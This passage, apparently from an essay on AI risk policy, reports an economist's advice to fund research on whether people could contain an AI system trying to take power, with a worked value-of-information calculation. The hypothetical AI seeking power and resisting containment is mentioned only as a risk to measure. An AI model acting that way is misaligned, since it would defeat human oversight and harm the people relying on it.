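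The economist's main recommendation was to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, especially whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take power. The value of this research depends on the spread of the distribution, even when the average risk stays the same. Suppose a policy halves the risk but has drawbacks as bad as a two-percentage-point increase in it. If the risk is known to be 10%, the policy has a net benefit of three points, and research into the size of the risk cannot improve the decision. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, adopting the policy immediately still has an average net benefit of three points. Doing the research first and adopting the policy only if the risk is 19% raises that average to 3.75 points. The research is worth doing if it costs less than the equivalent of the extra 0.75 points and produces an answer before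 the policy is needed.
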